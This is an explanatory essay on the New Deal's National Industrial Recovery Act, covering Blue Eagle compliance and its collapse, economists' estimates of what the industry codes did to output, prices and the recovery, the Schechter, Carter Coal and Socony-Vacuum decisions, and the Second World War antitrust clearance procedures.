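Because codes took so long to negotiate, Roosevelt offered every employer a temporary individual agreement in July 1933. The text, which the International Labour Office reprinted, set a normal maximum of 35 hours a week for factory workers and a minimum wage of 40 cents an hour, with some exceptions. Employers also promised not to raise prices by more than their costs had increased.

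Firms that signed this agreement or followed their industry's code could display a blue eagle with the words "We Do Our Part". The government asked shoppers to buy only from these firms. Johnson said losing the eagle would be "a sentence of economic death". He disliked taking firms to court and thought the threat of a boycott would work better than a fine.

Businesses took the emblem seriously at first. According to Taylor, the White House received 10,000 telegrams of support the day after the announcement, and owners of shops with no employees feared a boycott because the rules did not cover them. Johnson reported that 96 per cent of commercial and industrial firms had signed up by November.

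The NRA did not set up a division to investigate violations until October. After a written complaint, a field officer visited the firm and tried to persuade it to comply. If that failed, the local director invited the owner in for a talk. Only officials in Washington could take away the eagle, after a hearing and a final chance to promise compliance. To seek a fine or a prison sentence, the NRA had to refer the case to the Justice Department or the Federal Trade Commission. The first firm to lose its eagle, on 11 October, was a restaurant in Gary, Indiana. Its owner promised to put things right immediately.

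### Why firms stopped obeying

Most other violators faced no such penalty, and by the spring of 1934 the codes were breaking down. Complaints about illegal trade practices peaked in April and May. Taylor and Klein explain this compliance crisis with a simple model in which a firm obeys as long as

*(chance of losing the eagle × cost of losing it) + (chance of a court penalty × cost of the penalty)*

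is at least as large as the gain from cheating. That gain includes both the profit from undercutting rivals and the money saved by ignoring the code's wages and other requirements.

Suppose a manufacturer can earn an extra $400 by undercutting the code price and save $200 by paying less than the code wage, so cheating is worth $600. The manufacturer thinks that losing the Blue Eagle would cost $1,500 in business and that a court case would cost $1,000.

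| What the owner believes | Chance of losing the eagle | Cost of losing it | Chance of a court penalty | Expected punishment | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enforcement is serious | 40% | $1,500 | 10% | $700 | Obey |
| Officials seldom take eagles away | 20% | $1,500 | 10% | $400 | Cheat |
| Shoppers have stopped caring about eagles | 40% | $750 | 10% | $400 | Cheat |

The legal penalty is the same in every row. The owner changes course because of a new belief about either officials or shoppers.

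One firm's cheating can also change what the others believe. For example, the owners of five such firms might put the chance of losing the eagle at 60, 50, 40, 35 and 20 per cent. With the other figures as in the first row, cheating is profitable for any owner who puts the chance below a third, so only the last firm cheats in the first month. If officials do nothing, and each owner who is still complying lowers the estimate by ten percentage points a month, three firms cheat in the second month, four in the third and all five in the fourth, although government policy has not changed.

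In an ordinary cartel, rivals might punish a cheat by cutting their own prices. Under a code, doing so would also have been a violation. Honest firms therefore had some reason to wait for the government to act, especially if they hoped to pick up the customers of a rival that lost its eagle. They usually waited in vain. Of the 155,102 complaints that NRA offices handled, 564 reached the courts, or about one in 275.

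Accounts from the time fit this pattern. In December 1933 the entire compliance board of Lincoln, Nebraska, resigned because Washington had ignored the cases the board sent. The board estimated that only 30 per cent of local firms were obeying the codes, though nearly all displayed the eagle. David Mason, who ran the lumber industry's code authority, recalled that most firms obeyed for many months because they feared punishment. Then a few violators went unpunished and encouraged their neighbours to join them. By June 1934 the lumber code had almost no effect.

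The NRA lacked the capacity to punish many firms, but it tried to make them fear punishment again. Its chief lawyer proposed a "Machiavellian" plan to prosecute a few locally famous cheats so that enforcement would look widespread. Officials also looked for sympathetic judges because they doubted the Act would survive in court. Among district judges who ruled on its constitutionality, 80 per cent of Democrats upheld it and 71 per cent of Republicans ruled against it.

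To test their explanation, Taylor and Klein measured how much firms valued the eagle by counting how many advertisements displayed it. They used the first 25 advertisements in the Thursday issues of eight newspapers from August 1933 to June 1935. The share with the eagle reached 44 per cent in the autumn of 1933, fell to about 22 per cent by January and was around 5 per cent in 1935. Some companies removed the eagle from otherwise unchanged advertisements, which suggests they no longer thought it attracted customers.

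The researchers then compared these figures with monthly output in 66 industries between 1927 and 1937, allowing for government spending, the money supply and spare capacity. When the share of advertisements with the eagle was ten percentage points higher, monthly output growth was about 1.3 points lower. Real hourly earnings grew about 0.3 points faster in the 30 industries with wage data. Both results are consistent with firms following the codes more closely when they valued the emblem. Complaints about trade practices were also less common in weeks when more advertisements carried the eagle, with a correlation of −0.61.

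This evidence supports the model but isn't conclusive. Taylor and Klein acknowledge that the eagle may have lost its value because the codes were collapsing, and their data cover too short a period to establish which came first. Complaints are also an imperfect measure of cheating. A firm that has given up on enforcement may not complain about a rival, so a fall in complaints could mean that compliance was getting worse.

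The Ford Motor Company kept its share of the market without an eagle. Henry Ford refused to sign the car industry's code, and newspapers across the country attacked him for it. Several states announced boycotts, while Chrysler and Chevrolet advertised their own eagles. But Ford's wages and hours were already better than the code required, and the publicity meant that many customers knew it. A less famous firm could not count on shoppers to know why it had no eagle.

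Differences in costs also made some codes harder to sustain, because a low-cost producer gives up more sales by respecting a high minimum price and so has more to gain from breaking the code. In the macaroni industry, the head of the code authority spent 1934 pleading with officials to prosecute large firms that he accused of violating the price rules, while NRA departments disagreed about whether those rules were legal. Taylor and Klein's model also implies that cheating is more tempting in industries with many firms. Failed enforcement mattered much less where a few companies could coordinate without the threat of punishment, because they were still exempt from the antitrust laws.

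## What the codes did to prices, output and recovery

Wages rose in most industries under the codes, and output fell in some, mostly during the first autumn and winter. *Planning on the Potomac* (Hausman 2021), a review of Jason Taylor's 2019 book on the Act, concluded that some industries, but far from all, used their codes to restrict output and raise prices. Economists still disagree about whether the programme as a whole slowed or helped the recovery.

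### Output in 66 industries

Taylor (2002), in *The Output Effects of Government Sponsored Cartels During the New Deal*, found that the codes reduced manufacturing output. This result rejected the idea, as applied to the codes, that a cartel need not cut output. Some economists hold that view because firms that know their rivals' plans may waste less, and they can share distribution costs or agree on common standards. If the savings are large enough, a cartel might even produce more than competing firms would.

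The provisions of a code also affected output. Using monthly figures for 66 industries, Taylor (2007), in *Cartel Code Attributes and Cartel Performance*, found that output grew significantly more slowly in the cartel months, and that industries with complex codes restricted output more than those with simple codes. The industries that did so most successfully had codes that limited new capacity, set production quotas or required firms to file data with a central board. Data filing stopped working in the spring of 1934, when many of the cartels broke down.

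This does not prove that the rules caused the reductions. Each industry drafted its own code, so industries that already cooperated well may have written more rules. The result for bans on new capacity is especially doubtful, because so much plant was already idle. The industries that obtained these bans may have been the ones best able to cooperate in other ways.

Taylor and Klein, whose study of the Blue Eagle also covers 66 industries, estimate that once an industry had a code, its output grew on average about 0.6 percentage points a month more slowly. Over twenty months, this would leave output about 12 per cent lower, although the actual loss was probably smaller because industries with idle capacity tended to grow faster. Oddly, growth slowed even more, by 1.2 points a month, between the passage of the Act and the approval of an industry's code. The temporary wage agreement of 1933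 may explain this, or firms may have paused after increasing production rapidly that spring.

The average also hides a change over time. When Taylor and Klein allow for the share of advertisements showing the Blue Eagle, their equation implies that a code lowered monthly growth by about 1.5 points in January 1934, when the emblem was still fairly common, but raised it by 0.7 points in 1935, when the emblem had become rare. A code that firms ignored should have had no effect, so the increase probably reflects something else, such as the general recovery.

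### Prices and profit margins

A successful cartel should also affect prices. One common test uses the price–cost margin, roughly the share of the price left after a firm pays for labour and materials. In 1994 the economist Barbara Alexander estimated how much of an industry's sales the largest firms had to control before its members could sustain collusion, and found that the codes changed this threshold.

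Krepps (1997), in *Another Look At The Impact Of The National Industrial Recovery Act*, found no such change when he used the same set of industries throughout. He also compared industries with and without codes and found no apparent effect on margins. His explanation was that many of the trade rules were impossible to enforce.

But margins are a poor test of collusion when a law is also raising wages. Suppose a product sells for $10 and costs $8 to make, a margin of 20 per cent. The code's wage rules then raise the cost to $9. Firms competing for scarce customers might be able to charge only $10.50, which would cut the margin to about 14 per cent. If they collude and charge $11.25, the margin stays at 20 per cent. A study of margins would find no change, although buyers are paying 75 cents more than they would under competition.

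*Did the National Industrial Recovery Act Foster Collusion?* (Vickers and Ziebarth, 2014) used census records for individual macaroni plants and found no change in margins after the Act. But prices became more alike across plants, changed less over time and responded less to costs, as they might if firms were following an agreed price. This pattern is somewhat surprising because the code authority had complained about large firms, but the price rules may have influenced most firms even though some ignored them.

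Cement allows a more direct test because it is expensive to transport, so a plant competes mainly with its neighbours. Suppose one plant can deliver a barrel to a building site at a cost of $1.50 and the next-nearest at $1.60. If they compete, the first can charge just under $1.60, and ten cents more if its neighbour's cost rises to $1.70. But if both have agreed to charge $2, that rise would not change the first plant's price.

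Chicu, Vickers and Ziebarth (2013), in *Cementing the case for collusion under the National Recovery Administration*, studied cement plant records from 1929, 1931, 1933 and 1935. Before the Act, a plant charged more when its nearest neighbour had higher costs, but afterwards this relationship disappeared. This is the best evidence that a code changed how firms set prices, though it covers only one industry and few years. The codes ended in May 1935, so a full year's figures for 1935 would mostly cover months without them.

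### Which industries managed to collude

Schuldt and Taylor (2018), in *Cartel Attributes and Cartel Performance*, found that industries cut output or raised prices more if they had a trade association before the codes. An association could help its members write workable rules and notice when someone broke them. In cement, the code had the most effect where the same companies competed in several regional markets and could answer a price cut in one with price cuts in the others.

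In a 1997 study that Taylor and Klein summarise, Alexander tested whether differences in costs made collusion harder. She measured these differences indirectly, by how much the size of an industry's plants had changed between 1929 and 1933. Industries whose plant sizes had changed more had smaller profit gains under the codes. She called the test "very rough", but her account of the macaroni industry supports the same explanation.

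Taylor and Klein also read Krepps as showing that industries whose codes required firms to file their prices openly were much more successful at raising margins. A firm could easily check whether a rival had filed a price, but it might never learn that the rival was underpaying its workers.

### Too many policies at once

Measuring the codes' effect on the whole economy is harder, because the government changed much else at the same time. Roosevelt closed the banks in March 1933, and the United States abandoned the gold standard that spring. In May Congress passed a law that paid farmers to cut production. The Recovery Act itself provided $3.3 billion for public works. The government devalued the dollar in January 1934, and large amounts of gold then arrived from Europe, increasing the money supply.

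These policies complicate the industry studies too. The 66 industries that Taylor and Klein studied include pork, whose code took effect in January 1934, a few months after the government paid farmers to slaughter millions of pigs. Either the code or the slaughter could explain a fall in pork production. Every code also had to raise wages. The average hourly wage rose from 35 cents in June 1933 to 43 cents a year later, and a firm might cut production because of the higher wages even if it never colluded.

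Neumann, Taylor and Taylor (2012), in *The Behavior of the Labor Market*, tried to separate these influences using monthly manufacturing data from 1920 to 1939. After allowing for the money supply, government spending and taxes, they estimate that the start of the programme raised real wages by 8 per cent of their 1930 level and reduced output by 17 points on an index set at 100 in January 1930. They also estimate that output growth slowed by 9 points a month.

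The last estimate depends heavily on the months just before the codes. Early in 1933 output was growing by about 6.6 points a month, and a year at that rate would have added 79 points to an index of about 90. Growth was bound to slow, with or without the codes. Some firms may also have produced extra goods that spring because they expected wages to rise, which would make the later fall look worse. Neumann and colleagues call their results "far from conclusive".

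Different parts of the programme could have opposite effects on employment. An essay from the Cato Institute, a free-market think tank, reports Taylor's estimate that the temporary wage agreement alone would have created 1.34 million jobs, because shorter hours spread the work among more people. Total hours of work still fell by more than 9 per cent. The industry codes would then have destroyed almost as many jobs as the agreement created, so the number of people with jobs might have changed little even as the amount of work fell.

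### The case that the codes prolonged the Depression

Recoveries from deep slumps are usually strong, and wages are usually low while many people are looking for work. After 1933, however, the American recovery was weak, and wages in several industries rose well above their previous trend. *New Deal Policies and the Persistence of the Great Depression* (Ohanian and Cole, 2001) attributes both to a government policy that let firms collude if they paid their workers more.

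In their model, part of the economy consists of cartels and the rest is competitive. Workers who already have jobs in a cartelised industry bargain with their employers for a share of the extra profit. They also influence how many people the industry hires, and they prefer to keep the workforce small so that each worker gets a larger share. Wages stay high even though people outside the industry would work for less. The industry produces less, which reduces output and investment in the rest of the economy.

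Ohanian and Cole chose the model's parameters so that its cartel wages matched actual wages in the industries the policies covered. Output in the model is about 23 per cent below trend in 1934 and still 14 per cent below in 1939, which is close to what happened. They estimated that the policies accounted for about 60 per cent of the gap between output and its trend. In the model, the main damage came from linking collusion to high wages, and collusion alone would have done much less harm.

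Hours of work also recovered slowly. In their newspaper article *How Government Prolonged the Depression*, Cole and Ohanian report that total hours worked per adult were 27 per cent below their 1929 level in 1933 and still 21 per cent below it in 1939. They calculate that productivity growth alone should have returned employment to normal by 1936.

But the codes ended in 1935, so this estimate reflects New Deal labour and competition policy over the whole decade. The National Labor Relations Act, which protected workers' right to form unions, replaced part of the Recovery Act that July. It had little effect until the Supreme Court unexpectedly upheld it in April 1937. Union membership rose from 13 per cent of workers outside farming in 1936 to 27 per cent in 1938, according to figures collected by Neumann and colleagues. High wages in 1939 are therefore weak evidence of the codes' effects.

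The size of the shortfall also depends on whether output was at its normal level in 1929, as Ohanian and Cole assume. Eggertsson (2006), in *Was the New Deal Contractionary?*, estimates that it was already 10 per cent above trend that year. If both trends grow at the same rate, output 14 per cent below Ohanian and Cole's trend is only about 5 per cent below Eggertsson's. Eggertsson also points out that output grew by 39 per cent between 1933 and 1937, and that comparisons using 1939 include the effects of a separate recession in 1937 and 1938.

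### The case that they helped

Eggertsson argues that the codes helped because they made people expect higher prices. Interest rates on safe short-term loans had fallen almost to zero by early 1933, so the Federal Reserve could not cut them much further. But prices were falling quickly, which made borrowing expensive. A merchant who borrowed $1,000 without interest to buy goods, and sold them a year later after prices had fallen 10 per cent, would receive $900 and still owe $1,000. If prices rose 3 per cent instead, the merchant would make $30.

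The cost of borrowing after allowing for expected inflation is the real interest rate. With one parameter set to the value Eggertsson uses, spending in the model follows a simple rule:

*spending now = expected future spending − (interest rate − expected inflation − efficient rate)*

Both kinds of spending are measured relative to normal. The efficient rate is the real interest rate at which people would buy everything the economy could produce if markets worked well. Eggertsson supposes that it fell to −3 per cent a year during the Depression. With the nominal interest rate stuck at zero and prices falling, the real cost of borrowing was far above that. People therefore spent less, which pushed prices down further and led people to expect them to keep falling.

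Codes that let firms and workers raise prices and wages could break this spiral. If people expected prices to stop falling, the real interest rate would drop and spending would increase, even though each cartel wanted to sell less. This works only in unusual conditions, because in normal times a central bank would raise interest rates to stop the inflation, and the codes would reduce output.

In an open letter to Roosevelt in December 1933, John Maynard Keynes welcomed price increases that came from more spending but warned that forcing prices up by restricting output would delay recovery. Eggertsson replies that Keynes overlooked the effect of expected prices on the real cost of borrowing.

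### Why the two models disagree

Eggertsson tested both views using the same evidence on wages. Ohanian and Cole had matched their model to manufacturing wages that were 20 per cent above trend in 1939. The cartelised sector made up 32 per cent of their economy, so wages overall were about 6 per cent too high. Eggertsson put that figure into his own model twice, with these results:

| Assumption about prices | Output without the policies | Output with the policies |
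|---|---|---|
| Prices adjust slowly, during a deflationary slump | 30% below normal | 4.5% below normal |
| Prices adjust immediately | Normal | 8.5% below normal |

Most prices do not adjust immediately, so Eggertsson's assumption is more realistic. But he chose the size of the shock to produce the 30 per cent collapse, and his model leaves out the other recovery policies. Wholesale prices began to rise in March 1933, three months before Roosevelt signed the Act. If leaving the gold standard and devaluing the dollar had already convinced people that deflation was over, the codes would have contributed much less to the recovery.

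The result also depends on how long people expected the slump to last. Eggertsson assumes ten quarters. With his other parameters unchanged, the model's solution breaks down at twelve because the predicted fall in output becomes unlimited. His equations still have a solution in which output is constant throughout the slump, but in that solution the codes reduce output.

The Cato Institute essay makes a different objection. People whose wages rise because of a code may not expect to earn more, since they are also more likely to lose their jobs. If they expect the country to be poorer, they will spend less, and the efficient interest rate will fall too. Eggertsson's answer depends partly on the codes being temporary, and the Act was due to expire after two years. But Taylor and Klein report that many business owners expected Congress to renew it, and the essay's objection is stronger the longer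 people expected the restrictions to last.

Both sides cite the fact that real interest rates were low after 1933 while output was still depressed. Cole and Ohanian think such low rates should have produced a boom, so the cartels and high wages must have been holding production back. Eggertsson thinks the weak output shows that even these rates were still too high. These facts alone cannot settle which of them is right.

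The industry studies cannot settle whether the codes helped the economy as a whole either. If the codes lowered real interest rates, they would have raised spending throughout the economy, including in industries that had no code. A comparison between industries would miss this benefit. It could correctly show that codes reduced output in the industries that used them, even if the whole economy gained.

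Eggertsson has shown that policies like the codes could have helped the recovery under certain conditions, but there is little direct evidence that the codes did. Monthly data show that output rose rapidly before the codes, fell when they began and grew strongly after they ended, so they more likely slowed the recovery than helped it. The estimate of 60 per cent covers too many other policies to measure the harm the codes did.

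### After the codes

Manufacturing output was 7 per cent lower when the codes ended in May 1935 than when the programme took effect in August 1933. It then rose by 41 per cent in less than two years. Neumann and colleagues attribute only part of this rise to the end of the codes, because the money supply was also growing quickly and the government was running large deficits. After allowing for both, they estimate that growth rose by about 1.8 index points a month once the codes ended. Real wages hardly fell, although employers were free to cut them.

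Some collusion may have survived. Krepps found that the easily enforced rules still affected the relationship between an industry's concentration and its margins after the Act ended. Cement prices in 1935 showed no link to neighbours' costs, which is consistent with this, though annual figures cannot show whether the plants were still colluding in December. Firms in a concentrated industry had spent nearly two years learning each other's prices, and they still had that knowledge when the codes ended.

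Other New Deal cartels kept their legal protection. *The Economic Performance of Cartels* (Schmitz, Qi and Bridgman, 2009) studies one in sugar manufacturing that lasted from 1934 to 1974. The government enforced quotas on domestic sales and imports, so sugar companies did not have to rely on their rivals' promises.

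## What the courts decided: Schechter and Socony-Vacuum

In May 1935 the Supreme Court ended the codes in Schechter, a case about four brothers who sold chickens in Brooklyn. The ruling limited the power that Congress could hand to an industry. Five years later, in Socony-Vacuum, the Court upheld the convictions of oil companies that had kept up a gasoline-buying scheme after their code ended. That decision showed that an official's informal encouragement gave companies little protection.

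### The chicken sellers of Brooklyn

New York was the country's largest market for live poultry, and 96 per cent of the birds came from other states, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *A. L. A. Schechter Poultry Corp. et al. v. United States* (1935). Joseph, Martin, Alex and Aaron Schechter ran two slaughterhouse companies in the city. They bought live birds, mostly from dealers there, and usually sold them within a day to local shops and butchers.

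Roosevelt approved a code for the trade in April 1934, at the request of associations that represented about 90 per cent of it. The code set a 40-hour week, a minimum wage of 50 cents an hour, and a minimum number of workers for each slaughterhouse based on its sales. Firms had to report their prices and sales every week.

The code also required "straight killing", which meant that a butcher had to buy a whole or half coop and take the birds as they came, apart from the culls. The government argued that early buyers would otherwise pick out the best chickens and drag down the price of the rest.

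Prosecutors charged the Schechters with 60 offences and won convictions on 19. Ten were for letting customers choose individual chickens, two were for breaking wage and hour rules, and one was for selling a butcher an unfit chicken. The others included selling uninspected birds and filing false reports or failing to file any. An appeals court reversed the two wage and hour convictions but upheld the other 17. On 27 May 1935 the Supreme Court unanimously threw those out too.

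### Who had made the law

The government argued that the Depression justified unusual measures. Chief Justice Charles Evans Hughes replied, "Extraordinary conditions do not create or enlarge constitutional power." The government also described the codes as cooperation among businesses. Hughes pointed out that the Act did more than give privileges or immunities to firms that volunteered, because a firm that had never agreed to a code could still commit a crime by breaking it. That objection does not obviously apply to a law that exempts willing firms from antitrust suits and imposes nothing on other firms.

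The first of the Court's two holdings concerned delegation. The Constitution gives legislative power to Congress, which may set a policy and a standard and let officials fill in the details. But the Recovery Act never defined "fair competition". It listed broad aims, such as fuller use of factories, better labour standards and the conservation of natural resources, and a code could contain almost anything that might serve one of them.

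Hughes thought the findings the President had to make before approving a code did little to limit its contents. Sponsors had to represent their industry, but that requirement concerned only who proposed the rules. As long as they avoided monopoly, sponsors could ask for nearly anything. Hughes concluded that the President's discretion was "virtually unfettered".

The government replied that trade groups knew their industries best, and that Congress had relied on such knowledge before. For example, Congress had recognised miners' local customs about claims and used outside expertise to set the standard height of the drawbars that connect railway wagons. Hughes did not object to that sort of help, but he said that letting trade associations write laws for the recovery of their own industries was "unknown to our law".

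He contrasted the codes with the Federal Trade Commission, which also had to apply a vague phrase, "unfair methods of competition". The Commission judged particular cases, and in each it had to issue a formal complaint, give notice, hold a hearing and support its findings with evidence. A court could then review the result. The Recovery Act required nothing comparable. Roosevelt's order approving the poultry code recorded that hearings had taken place, but the president was free to ignore whatever his officials reported.

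Under the Recovery Act, the poultry trade proposed a ban on letting butchers choose individual chickens, the President signed it, and any slaughterhouse that broke it was committing a crime. The Federal Trade Commission, by contrast, would have needed evidence that a seller's conduct was unfair before ordering the seller to stop.

Justice Benjamin Cardozo, joined by Justice Harlan Stone, wrote separately. In January 1935 he had dissented when the Court struck down the part of the Recovery Act that let the President ban shipments of oil produced in violation of state limits. He had thought that power narrow enough to be lawful, but he called the power to approve codes "delegation running riot" and considered it too broad to be lawful.

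Cardozo distinguished between two kinds of code. The first would ban only practices that people generally regarded as unfair or oppressive. An industry could properly suggest such bans, because its role would be advisory and the President's approval would make them law. Cardozo wrote that when the task is cleaning house, "it is prudent as well as usual to take counsel of the ...". The second kind could include anything that might help the industry prosper. The poultry code was of this kind, because it banned sellers from letting a butcher choose a chicken, which was not a dishonest practice. The pencil makers' ban on colour printing inside their catalogues would have been just as hard to defend.

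The Court's second holding concerned Congress's power to regulate commerce among the states. The Schechters' birds had crossed state lines, but Hughes held that their interstate journey ended at the slaughterhouse. The government argued that low wages in slaughterhouses, where labour made up 50 to 60 per cent of operating costs, led to low prices, which affected shipments from other states. Hughes answered that the same reasoning would let Congress control rents and advertising, which are costs too. He held that the effect on interstate commerce was only indirect, so Congress could not regulate the brothers' wages, hours or local sales.

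### Power over a competitor

The decision also ended the code for soft coal. Congress replaced it in August 1935 with a new statute, which the encyclopedia entry *Carter v. Carter Coal Co. 298 U.S. 238 (1936)* describes as a "Little NIRA", after the initials of the Recovery Act. The new law taxed coal at 15 per cent of its sale price but returned nine-tenths of the tax to producers who accepted a code. The directors of the Carter Coal Company believed the law was unconstitutional but decided to accept the code because the full tax might have bankrupted the company. A shareholder sued to stop them.

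One clause let the producers of more than two-thirds of the country's coal agree on maximum hours with representatives of more than half the miners. Their agreement would bind every other producer that had accepted the code. A similar rule let majorities set minimum wages in each district.

In 1936 the U.S. Supreme Court called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because Congress had given the power to private companies, whose interests often conflicted with those of the rivals they would regulate. The Court noted that coal producers worked under different conditions, and that some also competed with natural gas and electricity.

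Suppose a mechanised mine spends 80 cents on wages for each ton of coal and an older mine spends $1.60. A 25 per cent wage increase costs the first mine 20 cents a ton and the second 40 cents. The owners of mechanised mines might vote for the increase because it would hurt their competitors more than it hurt them. The miners might vote for it too, and the older mine's owners would have no say.

Hughes disagreed with parts of the majority's opinion but agreed with this part. The Court also struck down the law's price controls because it thought Congress would not have wanted them without the labour rules. It did not decide whether they would have been valid on their own. Cardozo dissented and would have upheld the price controls. He thought the district boards had a real standard for setting minimum prices, because the statute required them to use the average cost of producing coal in the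 area. He expressed no view on the labour rules.

### Which holdings still count

The limits on Congress's commerce power did not last. The Court upheld the National Labor Relations Act in April 1937 and a federal minimum-wage and maximum-hours law in 1941, so Congress could regulate wages in a Brooklyn slaughterhouse today.

The Court still recognises the rule against delegating legislative power but has applied it much more leniently since the 1930s. Its most direct recent ruling on private bodies was *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, decided on 27 June 2025. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) requires telecommunications carriers to pay into a fund that subsidises phone and internet service. A private company, the Universal Service Administrative Company, manages the fund and prepares the figures that determine how much carriers pay.

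An appeals court had ruled the scheme unconstitutional. According to SCOTUSblog, a news site that covers the Supreme Court, the appeals court reasoned that Congress might have given the FCC too much power, that the FCC might have given the company too much, and that the combination, at least, was unlawful. The Supreme Court reversed, six to three. It held that Congress had given the FCC enough guidance, and that the FCC had kept all the power to decide and used the company only for non-binding advice, according to SCOTUSblog's case summary, *Schools, Health & Libraries Broadband Coalition v. Consumers’ Research*. The law firm Venable (2025) notes that the FCC can review and revise the company's calculations before they take effect.

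This is close to what Cardozo would have allowed in 1935. The Recovery Act gave the official who approved the codes no real standard to apply, and the coal law's clause on hours let the majority bind other firms without any official's approval. A statute that lets companies propose binding rules for their industry is therefore much safer legally if Congress sets a standard and a public official makes the decision. But an official with full legal authority can still approve whatever the industry sends, as the NRA's overworked reviewers came close to doing with the early codes.

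### Dancing partners

The oil industry's code dated from August 1933. After the huge East Texas field was discovered in 1930, the price of crude oil had at one point fallen to 10 or 15 cents a barrel, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *Socony-Vacuum* opinion. Many producers pumped more than Texas law allowed, and refiners turned this "hot oil" into very cheap gasoline. Small independent refiners that used legal oil had little storage, so they had to sell their gasoline immediately at whatever price they could get.

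Harold Ickes, the Secretary of the Interior, administered the code. He told the industry's planning committee in 1933, "Our task is to stabilize the oil industry upon a profitable basis." Charles Arnott, a vice-president of Socony-Vacuum, was a member of the committee. In 1934 an amendment to the code allowed large companies to buy surplus gasoline from small refiners if the government approved the arrangements. Ickes approved four such programmes, but they were short-lived, and the Justice Department questioned their legality.

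In July 1934 Ickes wrote to Arnott asking him to set up local committees to end price wars. Arnott's lawyer then told him that the letter was "not precisely an approval" that gave complete protection from prosecution, but that "for all practical purposes" it protected reasonable efforts to restore prices. The companies later offered evidence of this advice.

Early in 1935 a committee appointed by Arnott drew up a new buying programme. It expected about 17 independent refiners to have 600 to 700 railway tank cars of surplus gasoline each month. Each large company chose one or more of these refiners as its "dancing partner" and undertook to buy the surplus. The phrase came from an executive who had compared little-known refiners to wallflowers at a country dance. The companies signed no contracts and set no penalty for dropping out. Buying began on 7 March.

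Buying a fairly small amount of gasoline could affect the price of a much larger amount. The large companies sold gasoline to wholesalers under long contracts, and about 80 per cent or more of these tied the price to the spot market, where refiners sold gasoline for prompt shipment. Suppose a company buys 10 million gallons of surplus and sells 100 million gallons under such contracts. If its buying raises the spot price by one cent, the surplus costs it an extra $100,000, but its contract sales bring in an extra $1 million. It can also resell the surplus at the higher price.

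Between 4 March and 3 June 1935, the spot price of the companies' standard gasoline in Oklahoma rose from 4.375 to 5.625 cents a gallon. The average price at service stations in 28 Midwestern cities rose by one cent, to 13.56 cents before tax. Congress's February ban on interstate shipments of hot oil was also pushing prices up, as was demand for gasoline, which was 7 per cent higher in 1935 than in 1934. No witness at the trial tried to say how much of the increase the buying programme caused.

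### What the officials knew

On 12 March Arnott openly discussed the programme with the Petroleum Administrative Board, the officials who advised Ickes. The chairman asked whether it broke the antitrust laws, and Arnott said he did not think so. He did not ask for approval. The next day he told an industry meeting that earlier attempts to reach agreements through Washington had "disappeared in a sort of cloud of mystery".

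The officials' response was mixed. On 2 April Ickes wrote to Arnott that agreements which might conflict with the antitrust laws would "require specific approval after due consideration". Later that month the Board told Arnott that one of its representatives must attend every meeting about stabilising the market, and that everyone in the industry must have a hearing before any decision. Arnott's group considered these conditions impossible. But according to evidence the companies offered, the chairman asked Arnott in mid-May to stabilise the Pennsylvania market in the same way.

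Two weeks later the *Schechter* decision ended the code. Arnott's committee met soon afterwards and decided to carry on. It continued to meet every month until February 1936.

That December a federal grand jury in Wisconsin indicted 27 companies and 56 individuals for conspiring to fix prices. After the trial and the judge's later rulings, 12 companies and five executives still stood convicted. Each company was liable for a $5,000 fine, which it could recover by charging one cent more per gallon on 500,000 gallons. An appeals court ordered a new trial, but on 6 May 1940 the Supreme Court reinstated the convictions.

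The companies admitted they had never obtained the approval that would have made them immune. They argued instead that the officials' knowledge helped to show the programme was reasonable, because it aimed to remove a harmful surplus and return prices to normal. That argument could help them only if the rule of reason applied. The Court held that an agreement to raise, lower or stabilise prices is illegal per se, so a good purpose is no defence. It also did not matter that the companies had not controlled the whole market or that other forces had helped to raise prices.

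The Court also held that officials could not exempt an agreement simply by knowing about it, going along with it or tacitly approving it. Under the Recovery Act, an exemption required a code and the President's approval. The companies could not make up for the missing approval by showing that their programme served the Act's goals.

Under the formal procedure, the President had to make findings before granting an exemption and could attach conditions to protect consumers. This gave the public some protection, though it was weak in practice. If an official's silence had been enough, companies could have had the exemption without either check. The ruling can seem harsh because the same officials had apparently asked Arnott to extend his work to another state, but Ickes had told him in writing that such agreements needed specific approval, and Arnott had not applied for it.

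The Court held that even formal approval under the Recovery Act would not have protected companies that continued a practice after the Act expired. The oil companies had kept buying for months after the *Schechter* decision.

An encouraging letter or a government representative in the room was therefore a poor defence for firms that officials later asked to cooperate. If Congress had provided a way to get an exemption, firms had to use it before they acted, and stop when the law behind it ended. Otherwise, the Justice Department could offer them at most a promise not to prosecute. Germany invaded France four days after the Socony-Vacuum ruling, and as the United States began to rearm, the Department had to decide what it could promise the companies whose help the government needed.

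## Antitrust clearance in the Second World War

During the Second World War, the federal government protected cooperating companies from the antitrust laws in three ways. In April 1941, the Justice Department promised not to prosecute firms for actions that defence officials had requested in writing. From March 1942, the War and Navy Departments could get antitrust cases postponed. That June, Congress let the chairman of the War Production Board, which directed industry's conversion to war work, grant immunity for joint action that he certified as necessary.

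Many companies did not want to cooperate without some antitrust protection. Analytic Sciences' *Options and Cost of Improving Industrial Responsiveness* (1985), a study for the Federal Emergency Management Agency, quotes a 1940 speech by Bernard Baruch, the former chairman of the War Industries Board. He said the Socony-Vacuum ruling left "grave doubt" about how far an industry committee could get clearance under the antitrust law. In June 1940 the Attorney General promised protection whenever Roosevelt's new defence commission certified a need. But as rearmament grew, officials wanted a more formal procedure.

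Companies also had a commercial reason to hesitate. While the country was still at peace, officials wanted manufacturers to cut civilian production voluntarily to free metal and machinery for weapons. A carmaker that cut output alone would lose customers to its rivals, and Section 1 of the Sherman Act barred carmakers from agreeing to cut output together.

### Jackson's letter

Attorney General Robert Jackson set out the new rules on 29 April 1941 in identical letters to John Lord O'Brian, general counsel of the Office of Production Management, and Leon Henderson, who ran the price agency. Jackson had once headed the Justice Department's Antitrust Division, and he blamed the National Recovery Administration (NRA) for the poor state he found it in. He thought the NRA's philosophy was "almost exactly opposite to that of the antitrust laws", according to *Robert H Jackson at the Antitrust Division*.

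His letter left the decisions to officials. Hamilton, then head of the Antitrust Division's defence section, quotes it at length in *Utilization of the Sherman Act and the Price Emergency*. A defence agency could form a committee representing the whole industry, but the committee could only collect information and make recommendations. It could not set policy or press any company to comply. When the agency wanted companies to act, it first cleared the general plan with the Justice Department. The agency's general counsel then approved each specific request, and the agency itself sent it to each company in writing.

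Suppose officials wanted to save tin. A committee of can makers could report how much tin each kind of can used and recommend a thinner coating. Officials could then clear a plan and write to every can maker, including those not on the committee. But if committee members telephoned a reluctant competitor and told it to comply, they would lose the letter's antitrust protection.

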